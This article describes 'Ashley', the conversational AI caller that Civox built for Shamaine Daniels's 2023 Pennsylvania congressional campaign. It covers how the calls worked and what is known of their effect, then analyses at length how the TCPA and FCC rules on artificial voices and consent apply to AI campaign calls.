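# "Ashley", the AI Phone Caller in Shamaine Daniels's 2023 Campaign for Congress

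## The campaign, the company and how the calls worked

"Ashley" was a conversational AI program that called voters in south-central Pennsylvania in December 2023 on behalf of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for the US House of Representatives. A startup called Civox built it. Unlike the usual recorded campaign messages, the program composed replies to voters during the call and spoke them in a synthetic voice.

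Before Ashley, campaigns called voters through phone banking and robocalls. In phone banking, volunteers or paid callers work through a list of voters and talk to each one. Ashley did this job without a human caller. A robocall, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the word, is a call made with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or with an autodialer, which is equipment that meets a legal definition of automatic dialing. The main federal law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the FCC interprets and enforces. Tong and Coster (2023), in *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller*, a Reuters report from the week of the first calls, noted that the FCC was only then beginning a formal inquiry into AI and unwanted robocalls.

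### Daniels and Civox

Daniels, an attorney and three-term member of the Harrisburg City Council, was the Democratic nominee in Pennsylvania's 10th district in 2022. She lost by 8 points to Scott Perry, a Republican who had played a key part in challenging the 2020 presidential result. Democrats made the district a top target for 2024, and by December 2023 seven candidates, including Daniels, were competing for the party's nomination.

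Daniels's campaign had little money. Her committee took in $84,283 during the 2024 election cycle and owed $91,764 at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Daniels For Congress*, a summary of the committee's federal filings.

Ilya Mouzykantskii and Adam Reis started building the tool in May 2023. They founded Civox that September, according to PoliticsPA's *PA-10*. Mouzykantskii was a former fintech consultant based in London, and Reis was a software engineer in San Francisco who had worked on Lyft's self-driving vehicle. Reis had also founded Conversation Labs, which made the tool's conversation engine. He told Reuters he had built the product almost entirely on his own, and that a few years earlier the same work would have taken 50 engineers several years. Mouzykantskii said he would not take venture capital because it might tempt him to put profit before ethics. He also said he was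 setting up a committee that could force him to publish anything worrying about the company.

Civox proposed the idea to Daniels. She told Politico that she accepted it partly as a chance to guide "where the conversation goes" on AI in politics, and both she and the company said they hoped to start a public discussion. The calls were therefore a demonstration as well as a way to reach voters, and most information about them comes from people who wanted the demonstration to go well.

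The first calls went out over the weekend of 9 and 10 December 2023. Daniels's spokesperson, Joe Bachman, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the campaign had tested the system for weeks and was calling likely Democratic primary voters (*A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use...*). Civox said there were "thousands" of calls, and no report from the time gives a more exact figure.

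### One call, step by step

Tong and Coster reported that the software used each voter's profile to steer the conversation toward that person's key issues, but they did not specify what the profiles contained. When the voter picked up, a slightly metallic female voice said, "Hello. My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer", then named Daniels and her run for Congress. The voter was also told that the call was being recorded.

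Once the voter spoke, the software had to interpret the speech and reply. Civox declined to give specifics about its models, so this step can be described only from the general design of AI phone systems. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) describe that design in *AI Telephone Surveying*, their account of a system they built for opinion surveys. Speech recognition transcribes the person's words as they arrive. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates a reply from the transcript, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. If the transcript is wrong, the model responds to something the person didn't say.

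The hard part was timing. In Dawn's *AI bot ‘Jennifer’ calling California voters for Congress hopeful* (2024), an AFP report on a later Civox client, Reis said that "the mechanics of conversations and of speech" had proved much more difficult than the content. A convincing caller has to react quickly, interrupt at the right moments and give way at others. People do this without thinking, but software has to infer from a short silence whether the other person has finished or is only drawing breath. Leybzon and colleagues had the same problem in March 2025, more than a year after Ashley's first calls. In their first round of interviews, the program and the respondent sometimes each waited for the other to speak.

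Politico's reporters took test calls, and *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller* gives the fullest account of what the program said. Asked about Daniels, it described her as an attorney with progressive policies who works on affordable housing and economic disparities. Asked about Perry, it answered as a well-briefed volunteer would, saying first that Daniels "has concerns" about his involvement in the events of January 6, 2021 and his attempts to help overturn the 2020 election, and then that she is "committed to defending democracy".

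The program did not answer questions on other subjects. When the reporters asked where to vote, or how much money the AI calls were saving, it said "It's a lot to think about" and offered to connect them with a human member of the campaign staff. Daniels described the handover a little differently to the Inquirer, as an option for a real person to contact the voter. Neither account makes clear how often voters accepted the offer, or how soon a person followed up. Refusing to discuss polling places is odd for a campaign call, since a volunteer would usually help with that, but it is also cautious, because a wrong answer could keep someone from voting.

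The system recorded each conversation and tracked the replies to work out what voters thought and felt about issues. Campaign staff could read the transcripts, look for common themes and follow up with individual voters. In *Forget Deepfakes*, Jackson and Martin (2024), who interviewed both Daniels and Mouzykantskii, considered this analysis the more important half of the technology. No small campaign would have time to read so many transcripts, but generative AI could also summarize them into a short list of takeaways and actions. Daniels told them that if she had had such a tool in earlier cycles, her platform might have looked quite different. Mouzykantskii told the Inquirer that the system kept a record of why it made each decision in a conversation, so that developers could trace mistakes.

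Civox disclosed that Ashley ran on more than 20 AI models, some open-source and some proprietary, and could speak more than 20 languages. It would not identify the models or describe the data it had used to train or test them. Neither the company nor the campaign would give the price. After thousands of recorded calls, the founders said they had not decided whether to use voters' conversations to train the tool further.

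### Was it the first?

The claim that the tool was the first of its kind came from the people selling and using it. Mouzykantskii said Civox was the first company in the world to use such "game-changing" voice technology, and Daniels said her campaign was the first to use it. Politico attributed the claim to the creators, writing that they "believe" theirs is the first interactive AI-powered political phone campaign. The Inquirer stated it as fact in its headline, and PoliticsPA described the calls as a first-in-the-country effort.

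The obvious rival to Ashley is the set of robocalls sent by Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City. Two months earlier, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), Adams had acknowledged using AI to make his voice speak Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he does not speak. Those calls promoted city hiring events and were one-way recordings, so recipients could not ask questions. In *Greetings from Mayor Adams, generated by AI, in different languages*, the mayor explained that "once you put the script in", the software could deliver it in any language with his voice.

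Adams had already used AI-voiced calls from a politician, so Civox's claim holds up only in its narrower form, that Ashley's were the first election campaign calls in which an AI held a conversation. None of the reports on Ashley mentions an earlier example or describes a search for one. Others were close behind. By February, Sifry (2024), in *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*, had heard a three-minute recording of the AI caller in VotivateAI, a competing campaign tool, and found it "far more versatile and human-sounding" than Ashley.

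### How well the calls worked

There is little evidence about the quality of the calls. In Politico's test calls, the program stayed on its subject when reporters pushed it, which supports the claim by Daniels and Civox that they had trained it to repeat only factual information. But a few calls with journalists are not a demanding test. Wasim Khaled, the head of Blackbird.AI, a company that helps businesses guard against harmful uses of AI, told the Inquirer that developers cannot anticipate every case or make a system immune to hackers who want to embarrass a campaign.

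David Fish, a 63-year-old retired intelligence analyst and registered Democrat from Hampden Township, is the only voter named in this coverage as having received a call. He got his on Monday 11 December and spoke to both Reuters and Politico. He told Reuters that he could tell instantly that the caller was not human, but that the call had kept his attention and he liked its openness about being an AI. He told Politico that it took long pauses before answering, tended to repeat itself, and had to be asked "a couple of times" before it addressed what he really wanted to know. He thought it was good enough for a first contact with voters but not quite ready for full use. He also suggested an advantage that the company had not mentioned, which was that people might feel freer to ask a machine certain questions.

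Daniels later told Jackson and Martin that Ashley's longest conversation with a voter lasted about three minutes, so the typical call must have been shorter, perhaps much shorter. She also said that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley had cost her campaign much less. Such a poll would have taken nearly 18 percent of the roughly $84,000 her committee raised in the entire cycle, so a less expensive option would have been appealing. A pollster, however, tries to draw a sample that represents the electorate and can estimate the margin of error, while Ashley's answers came from likely Democratic primary voters who were willing to stay on the line with a machine.

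Mouzykantskii said the price was well below that of paid human phone bankers and above that of what he called "dumb robocalls". Campaign finance records do not show whether Daniels's campaign paid Civox. The spending categories in ProPublica's *Daniels For Congress July 2024 Quarterly Report* (2024), which covers early April to the end of June, include $7,519.72 for texting and $695.68 for telephone services, but the report does not name the companies that received the money. ProPublica's summary for the full cycle names no vendors either.

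Daniels finished third in the primary on 23 April 2024. Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District election, 2024 (April 23 Democratic primary)* lists her with 8,773 votes, or 14.4 percent, behind Janelle Stelson with 43.7 percent and Mike O'Brien with 23.2 percent. The result doesn't show whether Ashley's calls helped her, hurt her or made no difference, because nobody compared voters who got a call with similar voters who did not. The Social Science Research Council observed that several campaigns that put generative AI in front of voters in 2024, including hers, all lost and all drew wide press coverage. The coverage may have been useful to an underdog, but it came from the novelty, so campaigns would not get it once the practice was common.

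Figures are missing for how many people answered, how many hung up, how long a typical call ran, and whether anyone changed their mind, gave money or turned out to vote. Later research offers some idea of how many people might answer and stay on the line. In April 2025, Leybzon and colleagues used an AI interviewer to call 104 members of a US survey panel. Seventy answered, 29 of those hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished the survey. The panel members had agreed to take surveys by phone, had done so before, and were paid for it. A voter who gets an unexpected call from a campaign has less reason to stay on the line, although a campaign call also takes far less effort than a survey of up to 123 questions.

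The persuasion studies are less like Ashley's calls. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, describes experiments in which David Rand and colleagues matched 2,306 US citizens with chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political ads. Ashley's longest conversation was half that length. The participants had also signed up for a study, and a referee warned in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than distracted or cynical voters in a real campaign. It is unclear whether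 tailoring a conversation to the voter, one of Ashley's selling points, adds much. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

AI outreach may also put voters off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, varying whether a human or an AI chatbot would conduct it. People judged the AI version less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy, and thought worse of the organization behind it. However, they were reacting to a description, and someone who takes the call may feel differently, as Fish did.

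### Cheap calls and poorly funded candidates

Daniels argued mainly that the tool would help candidates without large donors, who cannot pay for callers, pollsters and consultants as wealthy campaigns can. By making conversations with voters cheap, software could let these candidates reach more people, in more languages, and early enough to shape their policies around what voters tell them. Daniels also said that volunteers often know little about a candidate beyond what is on their prompt card, and that she meant the program to work alongside them, not replace them. Reis told AFP that in future the campaigns with an unfair advantage would not necessarily be the best funded but "the ones with the best technology".

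He may have conceded more than he intended with that remark, since the best technology is usually for sale. Sifry granted that AI callers could help underdogs like Daniels, but objected that a rich candidate with no real base of support "could buy an army of these things". A poor candidate gains on a rich one only while the rich one chooses not to buy the same technology. Still, a campaign that could previously afford no conversations can now afford some, and that is worth having even if its opponent can afford more.

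Robert Forbes, one of Daniels's rivals in the primary, had a different objection. He described AI calling as "a lazy style of canvassing" and said it showed donors how little a candidate cared about their money. His point about donors is weak, because the tool's appeal was its low cost. The charge of laziness has more merit, since recruiting volunteers builds support as well as getting calls made. Sifry worried that campaigns with AI callers would put less effort into finding volunteers, though he allowed that the callers might instead free volunteers to knock on doors.

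Vice put the average pay of people who make these calls for a living at $16.35 an hour and remarked that not having to hire them was "sort of the whole point". Daniels's campaign answered that the software would end the exploitation of phone bankers, and cited the prison labor behind some of Michael Bloomberg's calls in his 2020 presidential run. This is a good argument against prison labor, but it does little for paid callers who would have liked the work.

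One objection to cheap calls is that they can become spam. Taryn Rosenkranz, a Democratic consultant, told Jackson and Martin that any way of reaching voters risks turning into spam once everyone uses it. Daniels was the only candidate using such a caller for a few weeks. If every candidate in a seven-way primary ran a caller like Ashley, the same likely voters would get all of the calls, and many would stop answering both the machines and human volunteers. This would do the most harm to the candidates who depend most on cheap ways to reach voters.

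Campaigns have since applied the idea to text messages. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, an NPR story from July 2026, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson argued, much as Daniels had, that generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less". He said that in almost all cases a human still writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies.

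## Whether an AI voice is "artificial" under robocall law

When Ashley's first calls went out, Reuters reported that no rules directly applied to them and that Civox's "personalized" messages did not qualify as robocalling. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told Reuters, "I don't know under what federal law that would be illegal."

They were right that the national Do Not Call Registry does not cover political calls. But they described the FCC's rules as restricting campaign calls that are autodialed or use a prerecorded voice, omitting the word "artificial". None of Ashley's answers was a recording, but the TCPA, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

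### The argument from the statute

That phrase appears in two prohibitions, one covering calls to mobile numbers and certain other lines and the other covering calls to home lines. Both have exceptions, chiefly for calls to people who consented in advance, so a call in an artificial voice can be lawful. Whether Ashley's voice was artificial is a separate question from whether voters had consented to the calls.

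The argument that Ashley's voice was artificial starts with the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice", under which either kind is enough. Congress presumably did not mean either adjective to be redundant, so a voice can be artificial without being prerecorded. Software synthesized Ashley's speech, and no person ever spoke the words. A reply that the program composed during the call can therefore be in an artificial voice even though nobody had recorded it. Personalizing the message makes no difference, because neither prohibition depends on how many people hear the same words.

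The argument that the TCPA covers Ashley is weakest on the meaning of "artificial". The TCPA defines an autodialer but not an artificial voice, and Congress in 1991 can hardly have had in mind a program that holds a conversation. A campaign could argue that the word refers to machines that speak but cannot listen. The prohibition for home lines gives this argument some support because it concerns using such a voice "to deliver a message", which sounds more like an announcement than a conversation. But the prohibition for mobile numbers omits those words, and Ashley did deliver a message when it named Daniels and mentioned her run for Congress.

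### What existed before the first call

Four months before Ashley's calls, a federal appeals court described an artificial voice in terms that closely fit Ashley. In *Lucine Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), Lucine Trim, who had received at least three marketing texts, argued before the Ninth Circuit that they used a prerecorded "voice" because the word can mean any medium of expression. The court held that a voice must be audible. Trim had objected that this reading would make the word "artificial" redundant, but the court answered that the word covers humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence".

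The judges made this remark in passing. The case was about silent texts, and they had written earlier in the opinion that they need not define "artificial". To support the remark, they cited a 2021 magazine article on AI voice actors, which is weak evidence of what Congress meant 30 years earlier. The Ninth Circuit covers western states, so its decisions do not bind courts in Pennsylvania.

Trim also argued that Congress had objected to calls with no agent on the line, in which people get a static message from something that can't respond to their questions or frustration. She wanted this reading to widen the law, but it would narrow the law in Ashley's case because Ashley could respond, which would have been useful to Civox. The Ninth Circuit did not take up the argument because it found the statute clear without it.

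On 16 November 2023, 23 days before the first calls, the FCC released a notice of inquiry, a document in which an agency asks for comments before deciding whether to act. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023) said that the FCC's authority already extended to AI "interacting with consumers as though they were live human callers", and that the existing prohibition on artificial voice messages "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices".

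The same notice also asked questions that suggested the law might not cover such voices. The FCC asked whether it should consider how far a technology works as the equivalent of talking to a live person, and whether an AI that answers questions might be less of a nuisance than a recording. Comments were due on 18 December, so the inquiry was still open when Ashley began calling, and a notice of inquiry is not binding. In December 2023, the FCC had said that it thought the law covered voices like Ashley's but had not formally ruled. Reuters's heading for its discussion of the law, "Legal gray area", was more accurate than the claim beneath it that no rules applied.

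### The New Hampshire calls and the FCC's ruling

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip the state's presidential primary. The calls used voice cloning, in which AI generates speech that sounds like a particular real person. According to the federal district court in New Hampshire, the caller ID falsely showed a number associated with a former leader of the state Democratic Party.

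The FCC's ruling came out soon afterwards. A week earlier, the agency's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had announced a proposal to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal", according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *FCC* (2024). Shortly before the ruling, the FCC also sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the fake Biden calls. Those calls were only part of the reason for the ruling. On 16 January, six days before Reuters reported on them, 26 state attorneys general had urged the FCC to treat AI voices as artificial.

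Rosenworcel's phrase suggested that such calls had been legal until then, but the FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), uses the word "confirm". Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, also wrote that the FCC "confirms" what the prohibition includes. The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February.

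The FCC's central reason for calling AI-generated voices artificial was that "a person is not speaking them", and it cited the description from Trim's case in support. This test depends on where the sound comes from, regardless of how well the program interprets speech or how good its answers are. The ruling covers cloned voices and voices that imitate nobody in particular, so it did not matter that Ashley did not imitate a real person.

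The FCC then ruled out the exception it had raised as a possibility in November, writing that the TCPA does not allow "any carve out" for technologies that claim to provide the equivalent of a live agent. It said this reading would stop unscrupulous businesses from exploiting any ambiguity. A program that converses as well as a person therefore still uses an artificial voice under the law. This part of the ruling bears most directly on Ashley, because Civox was selling the ability to converse.

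The commissioners accepted that some AI calls deceive nobody and that some people do not mind them, but concluded that the law still applies and that the consent requirement lets people choose for themselves. They relied on a finding by Congress that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". David Fish liked his call from Ashley and knew at once that it was an AI, but on this reading neither fact affects whether the voice was artificial.

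The FCC added that no commenter opposed its conclusions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the ruling does not cite any business that sells AI callers, on either side, and those businesses had the most reason to object. The supporters it cites are the state attorneys general and telecommunications companies and trade groups.

### What the ruling means for earlier calls

A declaratory ruling states what existing law means. If the FCC read the statute correctly, an AI voice already counted as artificial on 9 December 2023, before the ruling of 8 February 2024. Companies understand that such rulings can apply to past calls. In an earlier dispute over calling software, Yodel Technologies asked the FCC for a favorable declaratory ruling or, failing that, a retroactive waiver. The waiver would have been pointless if an unfavorable ruling applied only to future calls.

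This does not mean that Ashley's calls broke the law. Proving a violation would require establishing what kinds of lines the program called, whether the voters had consented, whether an exemption applied, and who legally made the calls. Under a 2013 FCC test, the caller can be whoever physically places a call or someone closely enough involved in placing it, so it might be Civox, the campaign or both. Press reports on Ashley confirm that the voice was synthetic but do not settle these other questions.

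A defendant could also argue that it had no fair warning in December 2023. The November notice weakens that argument, although the notice's open questions and the Reuters report would give it some support. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC generally has one year to begin penalty proceedings over an unintentional violation and four years over an intentional one, so only the four-year period is still running for the first calls. No court or agency appears to have made a finding about Ashley's calls.

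### Calls that mix people and machines

Ashley is easy to classify under the FCC's definition because software did the talking from the first word. A call in which a person takes part on the caller's side is harder to classify.

In 2020 the FCC considered soundboard technology, in which a live agent listens to the person on the line and chooses recorded clips to play in response. Companies that used it argued that this amounted to a conversation between two people. The FCC disagreed, writing that the agent's presence "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a prerecorded or artificial voice. It relied on this decision in its 2024 ruling on AI. If a call is still covered by the law when a human chooses every reply, it is probably also covered when a program does. The comparison is imperfect because the FCC also found that the companies had failed to show that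 soundboard calls worked as well as live agents, and the maker of a very good AI caller might be able to show this. The maker would still have to overcome the FCC's main position, which is that the TCPA has no exception for technology equivalent to a live agent.

The answer may be different when a live person opens the call. In *Moore v. Farmers Group*, a federal case in Illinois, a live operator spoke with a man and then tried to transfer him, but a recording announced that his number was on a Do Not Call list and that the operator should not transfer the call. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not* reports that the court dismissed his claim over the recording in October 2025 because to "make" a call means to dial, place or initiate it, and a person had done that. The facts were unusually favorable to the defendant, since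 the recording was there to prevent an unwanted sales call.

The Ninth Circuit issued a more important decision, *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, in January 2026. Jacob Howard had received a text in October 2020 with a video of Ivanka Trump attached. His phone downloaded the video automatically, but he had to tap it to hear anything. Two of the three judges agreed that the text was a "call" and that the video contained a prerecorded or artificial voice. They still ruled against him, reasoning that the statute restricts only using such a voice to begin a call. Howard's call had begun with a silent text, and he could choose whether to play the video.

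The majority also gave the examples of a live caller who asks whether the person is willing to hear a recorded message or complete an automated survey, and a business that calls a customer, puts them on hold and plays recorded information. The judges wrote that if the statute covered every voice heard during a call, it would also prohibit hold music, but only when the music had vocals.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She argued that the statute prohibits making a call "using" an artificial or prerecorded voice, and that the majority had in effect added a requirement that the call begin with one. She considered the video part of the same call because it arrived with the text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, also criticized the decision in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026). Backman and Taub write in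 *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (2026) that the decision appears to be the first from a federal appeals court to draw the line so clearly. Courts elsewhere could still side with Rawlinson.

Both decisions involved recordings, but the statute covers artificial voices in the same words, so the reasoning should also apply to AI voices. If a volunteer calls a voter and asks whether they would like to discuss the candidate with an AI, and the voter agrees, the call would fall outside the prohibition as the Ninth Circuit reads it.

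The outcome is less clear if the volunteer switches to the AI without asking. The majority's reading of the text would protect the campaign, because a person began the call and callers don't ask permission before playing hold music. But the judges also stressed that Howard had a choice, and that the law protects people from hearing a machine involuntarily. A voter who hears a volunteer say "one moment, please" and then hears the AI has almost the same experience as one called by Ashley, so a court might reasonably treat the greeting as a trick. The voter could also argue that the transfer was a second call, made with an artificial voice. The judge in Moore's case found that the facts did not support this "call-within-a-call" theory, partly because the recording had stopped the transfer, so a completed transfer to an AI would test the theory better.

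None of this helps with Ashley's calls, in which the AI spoke first and offered a human afterwards. A campaign could reverse that order, but it would then need a person free for every voter who picked up, and would lose much of the saving that attracted Daniels to the tool. Texting avoids at least the problem of an artificial voice, because under the decision in Trim's case a silent text has no voice, whether a person or an AI writes it.

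AI can also change the sound of a live speaker's voice. The FCC asked about this in its 2023 notice, partly out of concern for people with disabilities who rely on such tools, but its February 2024 ruling did not expressly address it. If a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, an altered live voice should not count. A synthesizer reading aloud sentences that a person types is more likely to count under that test, because the person chooses the words but does not speak them. Such a call has little in common with the mass calling that Congress wanted to limit, and a court might look for a way to exclude it from the law.

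### Whether courts will follow the FCC

The FCC's reading used to carry more weight in court than it does now. Under the Hobbs Act, challenges to FCC orders go directly to the federal appeals courts. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor lists seven circuits that had therefore required district courts, where TCPA lawsuits normally begin, to accept the FCC's interpretation. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, is not on the list.

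The Supreme Court rejected that view on 20 June 2025, in a dispute over unwanted faxes. It held by six votes to three that district courts must decide for themselves what a statute means while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's interpretation, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. If a voter sues a company over an AI call, the company can therefore argue in any district court that the FCC got "artificial" wrong.

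Some courts have used this freedom to reject the FCC's readings. The *TCPA Tracker* (2026), a digest of decisions from that spring, reports that federal courts in Georgia and Florida found text messages outside the TCPA, although the FCC has long treated a text as a call. A court in Maryland rejected the FCC's stricter standard of written consent. In Howard's case, the Ninth Circuit did not defer to the FCC but agreed with it that a text is a call.

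The FCC's reading of "artificial" has a better chance than most of holding up in court, because it rests on the ordinary meaning of the word rather than on the FCC's authority. The Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice in much the same way before the FCC ruled. Even the majority in Howard's case, which ruled for the caller, described the harm as hearing an artificial or prerecorded voice "rather than the voice of a live person". That leaves little room for an exception for machines that converse well. A campaign could still argue that Congress was thinking of one-way messages, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument when placing thousands of calls.

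No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a conversational AI voice is artificial under the TCPA. In the closest case, the League of Women Voters and three voters sued the political consultant Steve Kramer and three companies over the fake Biden calls. The companies settled. Kramer never responded, so in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment and ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay. A jury had acquitted him of criminal charges five months before the judgment.

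Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs, called the result an important precedent for challenges to voter intimidation with AI. It may be, but it doesn't help much in deciding what "artificial" means, because nobody appeared in court to argue Kramer's side and the fake Biden message was a recording. The law would have covered it as a prerecorded voice even without the word "artificial".

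## When a campaign needs consent to call a voter

The FCC's February 2024 ruling put AI campaign calls under the existing rules for artificial voices, which allow a campaign to call anyone who has given prior express consent, meaning permission given before the call. Some news reports wrongly said the ruling banned these calls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected them the same month in *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024), which notes that the ruling neither bans AI nor requires consent for using it to write text.

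Whether a campaign needs consent for a call in an artificial voice depends mostly on the type of line it is calling.

### Mobile phones and landlines

A campaign needs consent for even a single AI call to a mobile phone. The TCPA's exception for emergencies does not cover campaign calls. Congress also allowed the FCC to exempt calls that cost the recipient nothing. The eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the FCC's rule as it stood in July 2026, lists the exemptions the agency has made. They cover package deliveries, billing for inmates' collect calls, fraud warnings from banks, and messages from healthcare providers, but not campaign calls.

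The FCC is much more lenient about home landlines. It used to let noncommercial callers, including campaigns, make unlimited artificial-voice calls to them without consent. Since 20 July 2023, according to Venable's *New FCC Robocall Rules for Nonprofit and Political Calls*, the limit without consent has been three calls to a line in any 30 days. A campaign that wants to call more often can ask for consent during one of those three calls, which a program that can hold a conversation is well suited to do.

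On these landline calls, the message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and it must give a phone number at some point. Within two seconds of the identification, the caller must offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or key press, with brief instructions. If the voter opts out, the system must add the voter's number to the campaign's own do-not-call list and hang up immediately. The opt-out instructions suit a recording better than a conversation because they have to come almost before the caller has explained the purpose of the call.

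The consent requirement for mobiles also covers landlines in patients' and guests' rooms at hospitals and homes for the elderly. If a household moves its landline number to a mobile phone, an old list will still show it as a landline. The FCC excuses a caller who did not know about the switch, but only for the first 15 days.

### The Do Not Call Registry and autodialers

Registering a number with the national Do Not Call Registry does not stop political calls, because the registry covers only "telephone solicitation", which the TCPA defines as calls encouraging people to buy, rent or invest in something. Asking for a vote does not fit that definition. In October 2025 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a Do Not Call claim against CampaignSidekick, a company that sells voter outreach, because the texts were not solicitations. Faegre Drinker's *Court Finds Political Texts Were Not Solicitations,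 Dismisses Do Not Call Claim* (2025) warned that other political messages might count, depending on their content. A call selling campaign T-shirts, for example, could be a solicitation.

Under the U.S. Code, the Do Not Call provisions do not permit any call that the separate provisions on artificial voices prohibit. A volunteer may hand-dial a mobile number on the Do Not Call registry and ask for a vote, but the campaign still needs consent before an AI calls the same number.

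The TCPA requires consent for calls to mobiles that use either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Ashley's voice was artificial, so the campaign needed consent to call mobiles whether or not Civox used an autodialer, and would have needed it even if staff had dialed every number by hand. An autodialer must be able to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them, so software that works through a list of selected voters may well not qualify. That would help only a campaign with human callers.

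Whether a campaign uses an autodialer matters more for texts, because they have no voice. The FCC's guide for the public, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, says that campaigns need consent to send texts to a mobile phone with an autodialer but not to send them manually.

### What counts as consent

The FCC requires signed, written consent only for advertising and telemarketing. Spoken consent is enough for political calls, and the campaign may not have to ask for it. *What Political Callers and Texters Need to Know about the TCPA*, a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that under FCC precedent a person consents by providing a phone number without instructions limiting its use. In practice, a campaign can generally make automated calls to mobile numbers that voters and volunteers gave it directly, but not to mobile numbers from other sources.

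Under the FCC's view, a supporter who wrote her mobile number on a sign-up sheet at a rally has probably consented to a call from an AI, even if she expected to hear from a volunteer. That view favors campaigns, since few people who give out a phone number are thinking about synthetic voices. After the Supreme Court's McLaughlin decision, a district court could take a stricter view. A voter whose number the campaign bought from a data company has not consented, even if he is a loyal Democrat.

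Under the current rule, a person may withdraw consent in any reasonable way that clearly expresses the wish, and the campaign has at most ten business days to comply. A conversational program therefore has to recognize a spoken request such as "please don't call me again" as well as a key press.

### A hypothetical campaign and a real fine

Suppose a campaign has an AI call 1,000 mobile phones once each, without the owners' consent. Under the TCPA, each owner can sue for $500 or their actual monetary loss, whichever is greater. An unwanted call rarely costs anyone $500, so the likely total is $500,000. If a court found that the campaign had broken the law willfully or knowingly, it could award up to three times as much, or $1,500 per call and $1.5 million in total.

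If the same program instead makes the 1,000 calls to home landlines, the campaign needs no consent as long as it calls each line no more than three times in 30 days and meets the identification and opt-out duties. It therefore owes nothing for calling without consent, even if the voice and script are the same as in the first case.

The larger sums would be owed only if everyone sued, which in practice means a class action. Lawyers are already bringing class actions over AI calls. Inman's *Class action accuses lender of unsolicited AI-generated cold calls* (2026) describes a suit filed that February against Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, over alleged calls to mobiles without consent. Those were sales calls, but campaigns also need consent to call mobiles. Even a small case would have been ruinous for a campaign with as little money as Daniels's. At $500 a call, 169 unlawful calls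 would have cost more than her committee raised in the entire 2024 cycle.

The FCC can also impose fines, which go to the government. In June 2023, six months before Ashley's first calls, the FCC (2023) announced a fine of $5,134,500, or $4,500 per call, against John Burkman, Jacob Wohl and Burkman's firm for 1,141 political robocalls. The calls, made in August and September 2020, played a recording that warned people that if they voted by mail, police and debt collectors would use their personal information.

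Burkman and Wohl violated the TCPA by calling mobile phones without consent, whatever the message said. In *In the Matter of John M. Burkman Jacob Alexander Wohl* (2023), the FCC rejected several arguments that a more honest campaign might also try. The two men argued that the TCPA was not meant to restrict political calls, but the FCC found no sign that Congress meant to exempt them. They also blamed the companies that dialed the numbers, but Burkman and Wohl had supplied the recordings and chosen the zip codes and timing themselves. A campaign that chooses the message and the voters would therefore have trouble putting all the blame on a supplier like Civox.

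The two men also pointed out that many of the calls went unanswered. The FCC replied that a violation occurs when someone makes the call, even if nobody answers. The men described the calls to mobiles as incidental, but Burkman had not used the option one dialing company offered him to leave out mobile numbers. FCC investigators later identified the mobiles by checking the call records against a database of wireless numbers. A campaign could run much the same check before dialing.

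A campaign that told the truth would probably face a smaller fine, because the FCC considers how serious the violation was and how much the caller was to blame. The campaign would still have to prove it had consent for each call to a mobile phone.

### What nobody has reported about Ashley's call list

Neither Civox nor the campaign appears to have made public the facts needed to apply these rules to Ashley. Press reports do not specify how many numbers on the list were for mobile phones, where the numbers came from, or whether the voters had consented. David Fish told two news organizations about his call, but neither reported which phone he answered or whether he had ever given Daniels his number.

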